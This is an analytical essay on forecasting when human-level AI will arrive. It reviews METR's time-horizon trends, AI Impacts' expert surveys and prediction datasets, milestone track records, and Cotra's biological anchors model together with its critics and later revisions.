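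The rate of progress increased. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report of November 2026, found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. That multiplies the horizon by about ten in a year, compared with less than four at the old rate. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. At the old rate it would have been about nine hours by November 2026, but public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If the old and new tasks are comparable, AI was about 11 months ahead of the old trend after 20 months.

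Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures sped up when reasoning models arrived. It warned that the speedup might be smaller outside programming and mathematics. Models are easier to train in those two fields because computers can check the answers.

The newest evidence is harder to interpret, partly because it covers so few models that it is difficult to tell a jump from a change in slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The forum user dprkay (2026),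 in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that the published scores also fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before.

### Whether the scale can show a jump

A small improvement in ability may look like a jump on a chart of time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

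*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes the stronger objection that benchmark scores can show which model is better but not by how much. If so, nobody can say how large a jump is, or even whether progress is speeding up. Time horizons partly avoid this problem because hours of human work mean something outside the test, but Fithian's result shows that they are not an even scale of difficulty.

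The trend is fairly robust to errors in METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for such errors, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Plausible errors could still make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter.

Time horizons appear to be far shorter on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compared an extrapolation of METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for September 2026, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. Extending METR's trend predicts performance on well-defined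 tasks, and the trend for everyday research work may be different.

### How quickly AI is crossing the range now

On well-defined software tasks, AI has crossed much of the human range in years. METR estimated that GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023. Less than four years later, in November 2026, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, according to Kinniment and colleagues. The period is six and a half years if counted from GPT-3, which had a horizon of about nine seconds in 2020. Task length is not the same as skill, so neither starting point is exactly a beginner's level, but both periods are far shorter than the decades that chess and Go took.

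AI is further behind on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Grace had expected AI to pass through the human range at different times for different skills, and this is still happening. But a forecaster using the crossing times she measured would have expected AI to take decades to cross that range in programming.

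## What researchers said about dates and rates of progress

AI Impacts also collected other people's forecasts. In the public predictions it re-analysed in 2015, the median date for human-level AI was in the 2030s. The machine-learning researchers it surveyed in 2016 gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061, but they didn't expect machines to be able to do every job until about 2136. Those two dates should be almost the same. By 2023 the date for every task had moved to 2047.

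### Sixty-five public predictions

MIRI commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to gather public predictions of human-level AI, which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala then analysed. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* cut the collection from 95 entries to 65 by removing duplicates, survey summaries, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and some entries whose collection looked biased. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, including those in surveys.

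Few people who predict when AI will arrive state a probability, so an analyst has to infer one. Armstrong wrote in *AI timeline predictions* that he had to judge whether a phrase such as "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date. AI Impacts looked in each statement for the latest year in which the person implied that AI was still less likely than not, and the earliest year by which they implied it was more likely than not. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the first date, while "about 2045" gives 2045 for both. The median was 2033 for the first date and 2037 for the second.

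The second date can be later than the one the person expected. If an interviewer asks whether AI will exist in 2060, someone who expects it by 2020 will say yes, and the dataset will record 2060.

Predicted dates differed widely between groups. For each group, the table shows the median year by which predictions made from 2000 onwards implied that AI was more likely than not. The first row covers researchers who were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

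| Group | Predictions | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

Paul Christiano sorted most of the people into groups from his own knowledge of them. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* says he didn't think he had looked at their predicted dates first, though he probably knew some of them. The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers was about five years among the most optimistic in each group and at least sixty years among the least optimistic, according to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.

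One explanation is that people who expect general AI soon are more likely to work on it. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* concluded that this selection probably makes AI experts' dates too early, and AGI experts' dates more so, by something on the order of decades.

People who volunteer a prediction may also differ from those who answer a survey, since people with surprising views have more reason to publish them. AI Impacts compared seven surveys and sets of interviews with public statements from similar groups. About half gave later dates than the statements, and the rest roughly matched. For example, the median date AI researchers gave was 2051 in public statements and 2062 in one set of interviews. The typical difference was around a decade, and the true difference could be larger because the dates taken from statements can be too late.

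Some of the oldest predictions had already failed. The seven that AI researchers made before 2000 had a median predicted date of 1988. All six predictions made before 1980 put AI closer than the dataset's median distance of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Apart from these early predictions, people before and after 2000 placed AI about equally far in the future, so the predicted dates moved later as the years passed. AI Impacts cautioned that this similarity isn't surprising, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another.

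### Whether people predict AI within their own lifetimes

People often dismiss AI forecasts on the grounds that forecasters choose dates they can hope to live to see. Kevin Kelly, who writes the blog The Technium, called this the Maes-Garreau law, after Pattie Maes and Joel Garreau. Maes had looked up everyone she could find who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. Each had predicted a date at about the time they would turn seventy, but her data no longer exist.

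If the Maes-Garreau law held for human-level AI, a 30-year-old should expect it decades further off than a 60-year-old does, so age should correlate strongly and negatively with the predicted waiting time. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017, which is practically zero. This is good evidence against a strong version of the law, though a weak version could go undetected in a sample of 65 loosely interpreted statements.

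It is weaker evidence against wishful thinking in general. Human-level AI would not directly save forecasters from death, as copying their minds into a computer might, so they have less reason to hope that it arrives in their lifetimes. AI Impacts also suggested testing whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner.

### The 2016 survey

A survey avoids some of these problems because the people running it choose whom to ask. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 people who had published at two of the main machine learning conferences, NIPS and ICML, in 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation offered payment and did not mention the subject, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views about it.

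Those who replied had fewer citations than those who didn't (2,741 on average, compared with 4,528) and fewer years in the field (8.6 compared with 11.1). These differences probably had little effect on the dates, since neither citations nor seniority predicted a respondent's answer. Answers varied much more with where people had studied. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, while those with undergraduate degrees from North America expected it in 74.

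The survey's main question was about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The researchers told respondents to consider what was feasible, not what people would adopt. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45.

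This was later than the medians in previous surveys, which ranged from 2035 to 2050, although machine learning had made a lot of progress in the meantime. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives a likely reason, which is that an earlier survey had asked about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, a lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply.

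### Every task or every job

Some respondents were instead asked when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. They gave a 50% chance of this within about 120 years, which is about 75 years later than for HLMI. Yet full automation should come no later than HLMI, because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task can also do every job.

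The medians before curve fitting show the same thing. Half of the respondents estimated the number of years until an event had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and the other half estimated the chance that the event would happen within a given number of years.

| | Every task (HLMI) | Every job |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |

In the second row, the answers differ by a factor of a thousand. Respondents also gave a median of 50 years for automating the job of an AI researcher, ten years longer than for automating all tasks.

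The forecasts also depended on how the survey asked the question. People asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing said 40 years, but those asked for its chance of existing within 40 years said 30%. Grace and her co-authors knew of no clear guidance on which form gives more accurate answers, so they averaged the two to get their headline figure of 45 years.

Nobody has established why the dates for tasks and jobs are so far apart. Before answering about all jobs, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Picturing one job that is hard to automate may have led them to choose a later date than thinking about "every task" in the abstract would have.

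Respondents may also have counted the time businesses take to adopt new machines. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the jobs question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the definition concerns only whether such machines could be built. Respondents, who had twelve minutes for the whole survey, could easily have read it the same way. But adoption delays seem too small to explain the 75-year gap. A contributor to *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a forum discussion of the gap, allowed for high initial costs and legal limits and still expected only a slight delay.

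Whatever the cause, a forecaster can't treat either number as what researchers believe. Most respondents had probably never settled on a date before they were asked for one. They also knew little about one another's views. Their forecasts varied enormously, but more than half of those asked thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher.

### How far each field had come

The survey tried a third approach, in which respondents gave no date at all. It asked how long they had worked in their area of AI, and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If a field has covered a fraction f in t years and continues at the same speed, the remaining time is

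t × (1 − f) / f

A researcher who had seen a field cover a quarter of the distance in six years would therefore have 18 years to wait.

The economist Robin Hanson devised this approach and had been informally asking AI experts he met since 2012 how far their subfields had come in twenty years. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers, most of which were 10% or less. At 10% in twenty years, the rest would take another 180 years, and at 5% it would take 380. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was at least a century away.

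The answers varied with the subfield. Boi Faltings said that constraint satisfaction, the search for values that meet a set of conditions, had passed human level twenty years earlier. Aaron Dollar said that robotic grasping had covered less than 1% of the distance, which implies that human-level grasping is nearly 2,000 years away. In 2013, Claire Cardie said that natural language processing had covered 20%, which implies that human-level language is about 80 years away.

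The page's summary says that only one expert had seen progress speed up, but its table, which AI Impacts kept adding to until 2017, lists four who had and two who had seen it slow down. An extrapolation that assumes a constant speed for centuries is unreliable if progress accelerates even modestly.

The same calculation gave a very different result in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report a median projection of human-level performance in 19 years. One likely reason is that people looked back over different periods. Hanson asked about two decades, while the 2016 respondents had a median career of only six years, which then covered little except the recent boom in neural networks. In 2016, 67% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, and only 10% said the first half.

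Neither result forecasts HLMI, because each answer concerns a single area. Machines will not be able to do every task until the slowest area reaches human level, so a median across areas gives too early a date if everything else is right.

### How much slower AI would have been with dearer hardware

AI Impacts also used the survey to ask what drives progress. It told respondents that the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 20 over the previous ten years, and asked how much less AI would have improved if the cost had fallen only by a factor of 5. The median answer was 50% less.

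This is close to what one would expect if AI improves in proportion to the orders of magnitude by which computing gets cheaper:

1 − log(5) / log(20) ≈ 46%

Other respondents considered a decade with half as much of some other input:

| Change | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|
| Hardware cost falls 5-fold, not 20-fold | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Half as much effort on training data | 40% |
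| Half as much funding | 40% |
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% |

Researchers gave hardware and algorithms equal importance, which agrees with Grace's direct measurements in other kinds of software. The agreement isn't strong support for either result, because only 59 to 71 people answered each question and someone with no particular view might also write 50%. The five losses add up to 210%, so they can't be separate shares of progress. They overlap because funding, for instance, pays for both researchers and computers.

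The hardware question also left out spending, which accounted for most of the growth in training compute.

### Milestones that have come due

Dates for HLMI can't be checked yet, but the 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones. Respondents expected 20 of them to become feasible within ten years, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could achieve them in under a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023) checked which ones somebody had publicly achieved by February 2023. These are five of them:

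| Milestone | Year with a 50% chance | Achieved by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | No |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Yes |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | No |
| Write simple, readable Python code | 2024 | Yes |
| Make a video of a scene from a new angle | 2028 | Yes |

Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had been reached, while the forecasts had implied about 9. AI had done better than expected at writing text and code, and worse at games and robotics. Cardie's field was among those that moved fastest. An extrapolation from her answer had put human-level language 80 years away. Ten years later, Levermore judged that AI could answer factual questions better than an expert with internet access.

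Some of these verdicts are debatable, and Levermore's own 90% range was 7 to 15 milestones. Counting only public achievements probably understates what was feasible, since a laboratory that could have built an AI that beat people at Angry Birds may not have tried.

Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner. Levermore took this as a slight reason to trust their other forecasts.

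The score is less impressive than it sounds. Since 10 of the 32 milestones were reached, someone who gave every one of them a 31% chance would have scored

(10/32) × (22/32) ≈ 0.21

which is the same to two decimal places. Nobody could have known in 2016 that 31% was the right number, so the researchers deserve credit for getting the overall pace about right. They showed much less skill in picking which milestones would come first. Levermore's scoring may have hidden some of it, because it rounded many of their probabilities down.

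The largest errors may have been in forecasts about mathematics. In 2016, respondents expected AI to achieve a top performance in the Putnam competition, a difficult contest for university students, in 2050 and to produce publishable new theorems in 2059. By July 2024, the AI system AlphaProof had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Respondents to the 2023 survey still expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems.

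### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey twice with nearly the same questions, and extended it from two publication venues to six in 2023.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of automating every job | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap in years | 75 | 104 | 69 |

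The median date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in the next fourteen months. The larger sample doesn't explain the jump, because the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Since the median changed so little during six years of progress and so much after one product and the attention it received, respondents probably weren't basing their answers on a close reading of the trends.

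The other answers moved less consistently. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 21 of the 32 milestones moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year. Compared with 2016, the expected dates for 15 of 18 milestones were later, even though the date for HLMI was earlier.

The framing effects also persisted. In 2023, people asked for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while people asked for the probability of HLMI by given years gave answers that implied 34 years.

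No later survey in the series had published forecast dates by early 2026, when *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. Grace had written in July 2025, in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

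Other groups have continued to ask for dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* gives a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is later than the 2023 survey's date of 2047 for HLMI, even though HLMI is a harder standard. The institute's panel has also underestimated near-term progress. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, though the problems change over time and later sets could be harder.

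People who seek out forecasting exercises still give earlier dates, as they did in 2015. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its 2025 participants gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. They were about right on that year's benchmark scores and underestimated the growth in AI companies' revenue. One year is a short test, but it is some evidence against adding decades to such people's dates just because they volunteered to forecast.

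### What Grace thought the forecasts were worth

Grace and her co-authors don't treat these dates as a reliable guide to when HLMI will arrive. Their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and disagree so much that most of them must be far from the truth. Framing effects are another reason for caution, because averaging can cancel out individual errors but not an error that the question causes in everybody. The most extreme example the paper cites comes from another study, in which members of the public gave estimates of the existential risk from AI that differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked.

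They still consider AI researchers among the people best placed to make an educated guess, and recommend combining their answers with trends, economic models and professional forecasts. When surveys repeat a question in the same words, changes in the answers are easier to trust than the dates themselves. In 2023, even respondents who were asked the form of the question that produces later answers put HLMI 34 years away, sooner than the 2022 survey's combined forecast.

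The surveys also showed what the field as a whole thought. Before 2016, nobody could tell from public debate whether the researchers who worried openly about advanced AI were a loud minority. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and nearly half wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. Those answers describe opinion, so they are useful even if researchers are poor at predicting dates.

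## How later forecasts used these inputs

Open Philanthropy published two forecasts that drew on this kind of evidence. In 2015 Luke Muehlhauser concluded that people knew very little about when human-level AI would arrive. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra built a detailed model with a median date of about 2050, which many forecasters now consider too late. Reviewers have attributed the error mainly to the model's estimate of algorithmic progress, the input Cotra had studied least.

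### Muehlhauser's review

For *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015), Muehlhauser did no literature search because he had followed the field closely since 2011. He wrote that his report relied heavily on the work of Grace and Christiano, and his list of sources includes 23 AI Impacts pages. From these he took the collection of expert surveys, a chart of individual predictions, the warnings about selection bias and the 2015 dates for human-level hardware.

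He gave the hardware dates very little weight. Like Grace, he pointed to the wide spread of brain estimates and the trade-off between hardware and software. Most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck, but the allowances for software he had seen in hardware forecasts all looked like guesses. The hardware dates roughly agreed with expert opinion, but he thought this was weak support because many of the experts probably already knew Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts.

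Muehlhauser also used a much looser cost standard than AI Impacts did. His definition of human-level AI allowed a machine to cost up to 10,000 times as much as the worker it matched. If computing gets ten times cheaper every four years, that allowance makes a hardware-based forecast 16 years earlier.

His 70% confidence interval for the arrival of human-level AI was 10 to 120 years, and he called even that range unstable. He was confident, correctly, that it would not arrive within ten years. He also complained that almost no forecaster gave enough detail for a critic to find the number they disagreed about. Cotra's model provided that detail five years later.

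### How the biological anchors model works

Cotra's model estimates when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The model accounts for training costs, growing budgets and better algorithms, all of which AI Impacts left out of its 2017 calculation. When she announced the model in *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that many of the numbers were still changing and asked readers not to share the conclusions widely.

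The calculation has four steps:

- Estimate how many operations it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020.
- Reduce that number each year as algorithms improve.
- Forecast how many operations a dollar will buy, and how many dollars somebody will spend on one training run.
- For each year, find the probability that the largest affordable run is big enough.

The first step uses the "biological anchors". One is the computation a brain does over a human lifetime, much like Carey's childhood milestone. Another is all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. A third assumes a model with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes of information. The remaining anchors, which carry the most weight, assume a neural network that does about as much computation as a brain. Cotra used Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPS for this. These anchors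 differ in how long the network must act before it gets feedback on how well it did, from seconds to years, and longer waits increase the computation needed for each piece of feedback.

Cotra put 90% of the weight on the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low. The resulting distribution was very wide, with roughly even odds that 10<sup>35</sup> operations would be enough. That is a billion times the upper limit of 10<sup>26</sup> that Anthropic gave for most of its 2026 models.

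| Input | Cotra's value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Operations needed halve every 2 to 3.5 years | Hernandez and Brown, and Christiano's summary of Grace's 2013 report |
| Computing per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | Past chip trends and expected gains from specialised chips |
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling about every 2 to 2.5 years | OpenAI's compute trend and the cash held by technology companies |
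| Limit on spending | 1% of the largest economy's GDP | The Manhattan and Apollo projects |

Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes Cotra's reasons for these values. Chip prices had recently been falling more slowly than before, but Cotra thought it wrong to extend one slow decade over a period several times as long. She also expected a one-off gain of about sixfold from designing chips for neural networks. She guessed that by 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project, about $100 billion of it on the final training run.

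Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve more slowly than her evidence suggested. Hernandez and Brown had found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved every 16 months, and Christiano thought Grace's six domains implied a halving time of 13 to 36 months. Cotra did not examine Grace's report in detail, because it mostly predated modern neural networks and its results were hard to convert into the form she needed. She chose a longer halving time, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a general ability nobody has yet measured.

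With these inputs, the chance that somebody could afford the necessary training run was about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra gave 2050 as her overall median.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the method as well as the numbers. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict when AI will arrive by asking when computers could draw 20 watts, because machines use power differently from brains. Yudkowsky argued that the same is true of computation. A machine that thinks by another method might need vastly more operations than a brain or far fewer, and the number will change whenever somebody invents a better method. Even a perfect measurement of the brain would therefore not constrain the date, and neither would an average of several biological numbers if none of them is connected to the method that eventually works.

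Yudkowsky added that such forecasts had a bad record. He said that Moravec had used the same approach in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010, and that forecasts of this kind, including Cotra's, tended to put AI about thirty years after the date they were made. Yudkowsky expected AI well before 2050. He thought that if existing methods needed another thirty years, researchers would probably find better ones first.

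Several people replied that Yudkowsky had misread Moravec. In the disputed passage, Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to have enough computing power for a humanlike machine before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to have it by 2030. Christiano read this as a prediction that AI would have its large effects sometime between those years, with wide error bars. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo checked Moravec's 1988 book and found that Moravec had predicted human-equivalent personal computers in 40 years and machines that surpass people in every important way within 50. The later dates seem the fairer reading, since Moravec thought $1,000 was the price that mattered. Yudkowsky answered that Moravec might have changed his prediction between 1988 and 1998.

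Other forecasters' record is also better than Yudkowsky implied. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) accepts his version of Moravec's 1988 date, but notes that Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, used the same method around 2000 and got dates in the late 2020s. Those dates have not passed, and many people in the field now give similar ones.

The researcher Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on computing, citing AI Impacts' studies among his evidence. He argued that computing had grown by many orders of magnitude over the history of AI and the number of researchers by only a few, so computing was the largest source of change and deserved the most attention in a forecast. Christiano added a chess example based on hippke's tests. Modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less computing than the winner used, while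 modern hardware would have cut the cost more than 1,000-fold. Software looked far more important for reaching the 2015 standard of play, however, because the old programs could hardly reach it at all.

Vanessa Kosoy made the same argument against Shulman. She doubted that any reasonable amount of extra computing would let a 1960s chatbot like ELIZA compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu suggested that each method improves with more computing only up to some limit, and that new methods mainly raise the limit. Kosoy replied that this undermines Cotra's most important anchors, which assume that the methods of 2020 would keep improving up to a brain-sized network, an assumption nobody in the exchange could show to be true.

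Scott Alexander assessed the dispute in 2022 in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Two arguments persuaded him that the model deserved some weight. One was Shulman's, and the other was that human-made devices usually come within a few orders of magnitude of their natural counterparts in efficiency. The second is the most direct answer to Yudkowsky. If it holds for thinking machines, the brain loosely constrains how much computation they need. Even so, Alexander said little more for the report than that it should change a reader's mind by more than zero.

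### What Cotra changed

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and gave a 15% chance that it would arrive by 2030. She now counted a less capable system as transformative, thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected.

She also corrected her 2020 estimate of the price of computing, which relied on an old chip at its public rental price. A new chip gave two to three times as much computing per dollar, and large companies paid a third to half of the public price. Programs were also using about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Together these corrections lower her estimated price by a factor of roughly 6 to 14.

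Some readers suspected that Cotra had unconsciously settled on a respectable date first. In a 2026 exchange on Astral Codex Ten, a commenter pointed out that she had attributed her revisions mostly to further thought and discussion, and that they moved in the same direction as the general mood. Alexander replied that she had little freedom in estimating algorithmic progress, because only one suitable study existed. The commenter answered that the 2022 revisions had shortened her timeline without a simple increase in that estimate, so a reasonable version of the model could already have given an earlier date in 2020. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that social pressure produced the later date.

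### What the retrospectives blame

In 2023, Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model. It kept a training requirement like Cotra's (10<sup>36</sup> operations) and added the effect of AI helping with AI research. It predicted that AI could automate the whole economy by about 2040. The model assumed that effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, grew about 2.5-fold a year. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) tested the model and put the actual growth at about 12-fold a year.

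Using the measured growth moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also estimated that AI could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which implied a training requirement of 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> operations. That change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to 2028. After allowing for a slowdown in spending and a range of assumptions, he settled on an average of 2030. The 2.5% figure is the weaker of the two inputs, since he admitted it was hard to support with evidence.

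In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander judged that Cotra had been close on spending and chip prices but far too low on algorithms, which had improved about threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold. Her main source had measured progress towards matching AlexNet's accuracy, an old and fairly easy result, and algorithms improve faster on tasks at the frontier. Alexander says Cotra expected AI to get 3.6 times better each year, but her inputs multiply to only about 2.4. He also gives 3.6 as the measured growth in physical computing, so he may have confused the two figures.

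His verdict on spending needs a qualification, because Cotra's path to $1 billion in 2025 required spending to double every six months, which was near the recent pace. She expected much slower growth afterwards.

*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) instead blames the training requirement, which it calls the hard part of the problem and the part Cotra got seriously wrong. It rejects Alexander's argument that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and leave a plausible one in the middle, on the grounds that a method that produces absurd extremes gives little reason to trust its middle. For example, over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematode worms, whose nervous systems had no obvious bearing on how people evolved.

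The two sides also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new method has already appeared. According to the reply, reasoning models are the kind of change he had in mind. Alexander thinks they are too small a change to explain the forecasting model's error. Either way, Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late, though he gave no calculation that others could check.

The model's range was also too narrow. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had criticised Cotra for using fixed rates of improvement for chips and algorithms. If she had used a range of values for these rates too, the model would have given early dates a higher probability.

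### Other people's inputs

Hadshar ran Cotra's model with predictions for chip prices, spending and algorithms made in 2022 by superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. This moved the model's median date from 2050 to about 2090, with a range from 2065 to after 2100.

Spending was the main reason. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, and that cost to double every 8.4 years. By 2023 a run had cost more than $35 million. One team cited Carey's AI Impacts post as a reason to expect slower growth. Growth did slow, but the team's forecast was much too low.

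Many forecasters also relied on an outdated Wikipedia article for chip prices, and as a result some predicted future prices higher than chips already sold for. The superforecasters' forecast for algorithms, a halving time of 1.6 years, was better than Cotra's, although their question covered only image recognition.

### Varying one input at a time

A simplified version of Cotra's model shows how much each input matters. It uses single values in place of probability distributions and asks when

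S × P × A = 10<sup>35</sup>

Here S is the spending on the largest training run, P is the number of operations a dollar buys, and A is the gain from better algorithms since 2020. In 2025, S is $1 billion, A is 4, and P is 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>, about a tenth of the figure Cotra used after her 2022 corrections. All three double every 2.5 years, but S is capped at 1% of American GDP. The cap is assumed to be $300 billion in 2025 and to grow 3% a year.

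The product starts at 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> and grows 2.3-fold a year, so the wait is

log(10<sup>35</sup> / (1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup>)) / log(2.3) ≈ 21.6 years

This gives a date of about 2047, close to the full model's. The table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Input | Changed to | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Threefold a year, as Alexander reports | 13 years earlier |
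| Algorithms | Halving every 16 months, as Hernandez and Brown found | 6 years earlier |
| Training requirement | 5,000 times lower, like Crox's reduction | 10 years earlier |
| Brain's computing | 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPS, AI Impacts' low estimate | 6 years later |
| Brain's computing | 3.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOPS, AI Impacts' high estimate | 17 years later |
| Spending | No growth after 2025 | 11 years later |
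| Spending | 3.4-fold a year, the measured rate | Less than 1 year earlier |
| Computing per dollar | 49% a year, the measured rate | 3 years earlier |
| Computing per dollar | Tenfold every 12 years, AI Impacts' 2017 rate | 3 years later |
| Computing per dollar | Tenfold every 4 years, AI Impacts' 2015 rate | 6 years earlier |

Of the rates measured since, algorithmic progress moves the date most. Raising it from 1.3-fold to threefold a year doubles the orders of magnitude that the product gains each year. The lowest and highest estimates from studies of language models, 2.1-fold and sixfold, move the date 10 and 17 years earlier, respectively. These figures assume that gains measured on today's models would also reduce a requirement of 10<sup>35</sup> operations, and nobody can test that assumption.

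Grace's report would not have prevented the error. Christiano's range for it, 13 to 36 months, moves the date anywhere from 8 years earlier to 2 years later.

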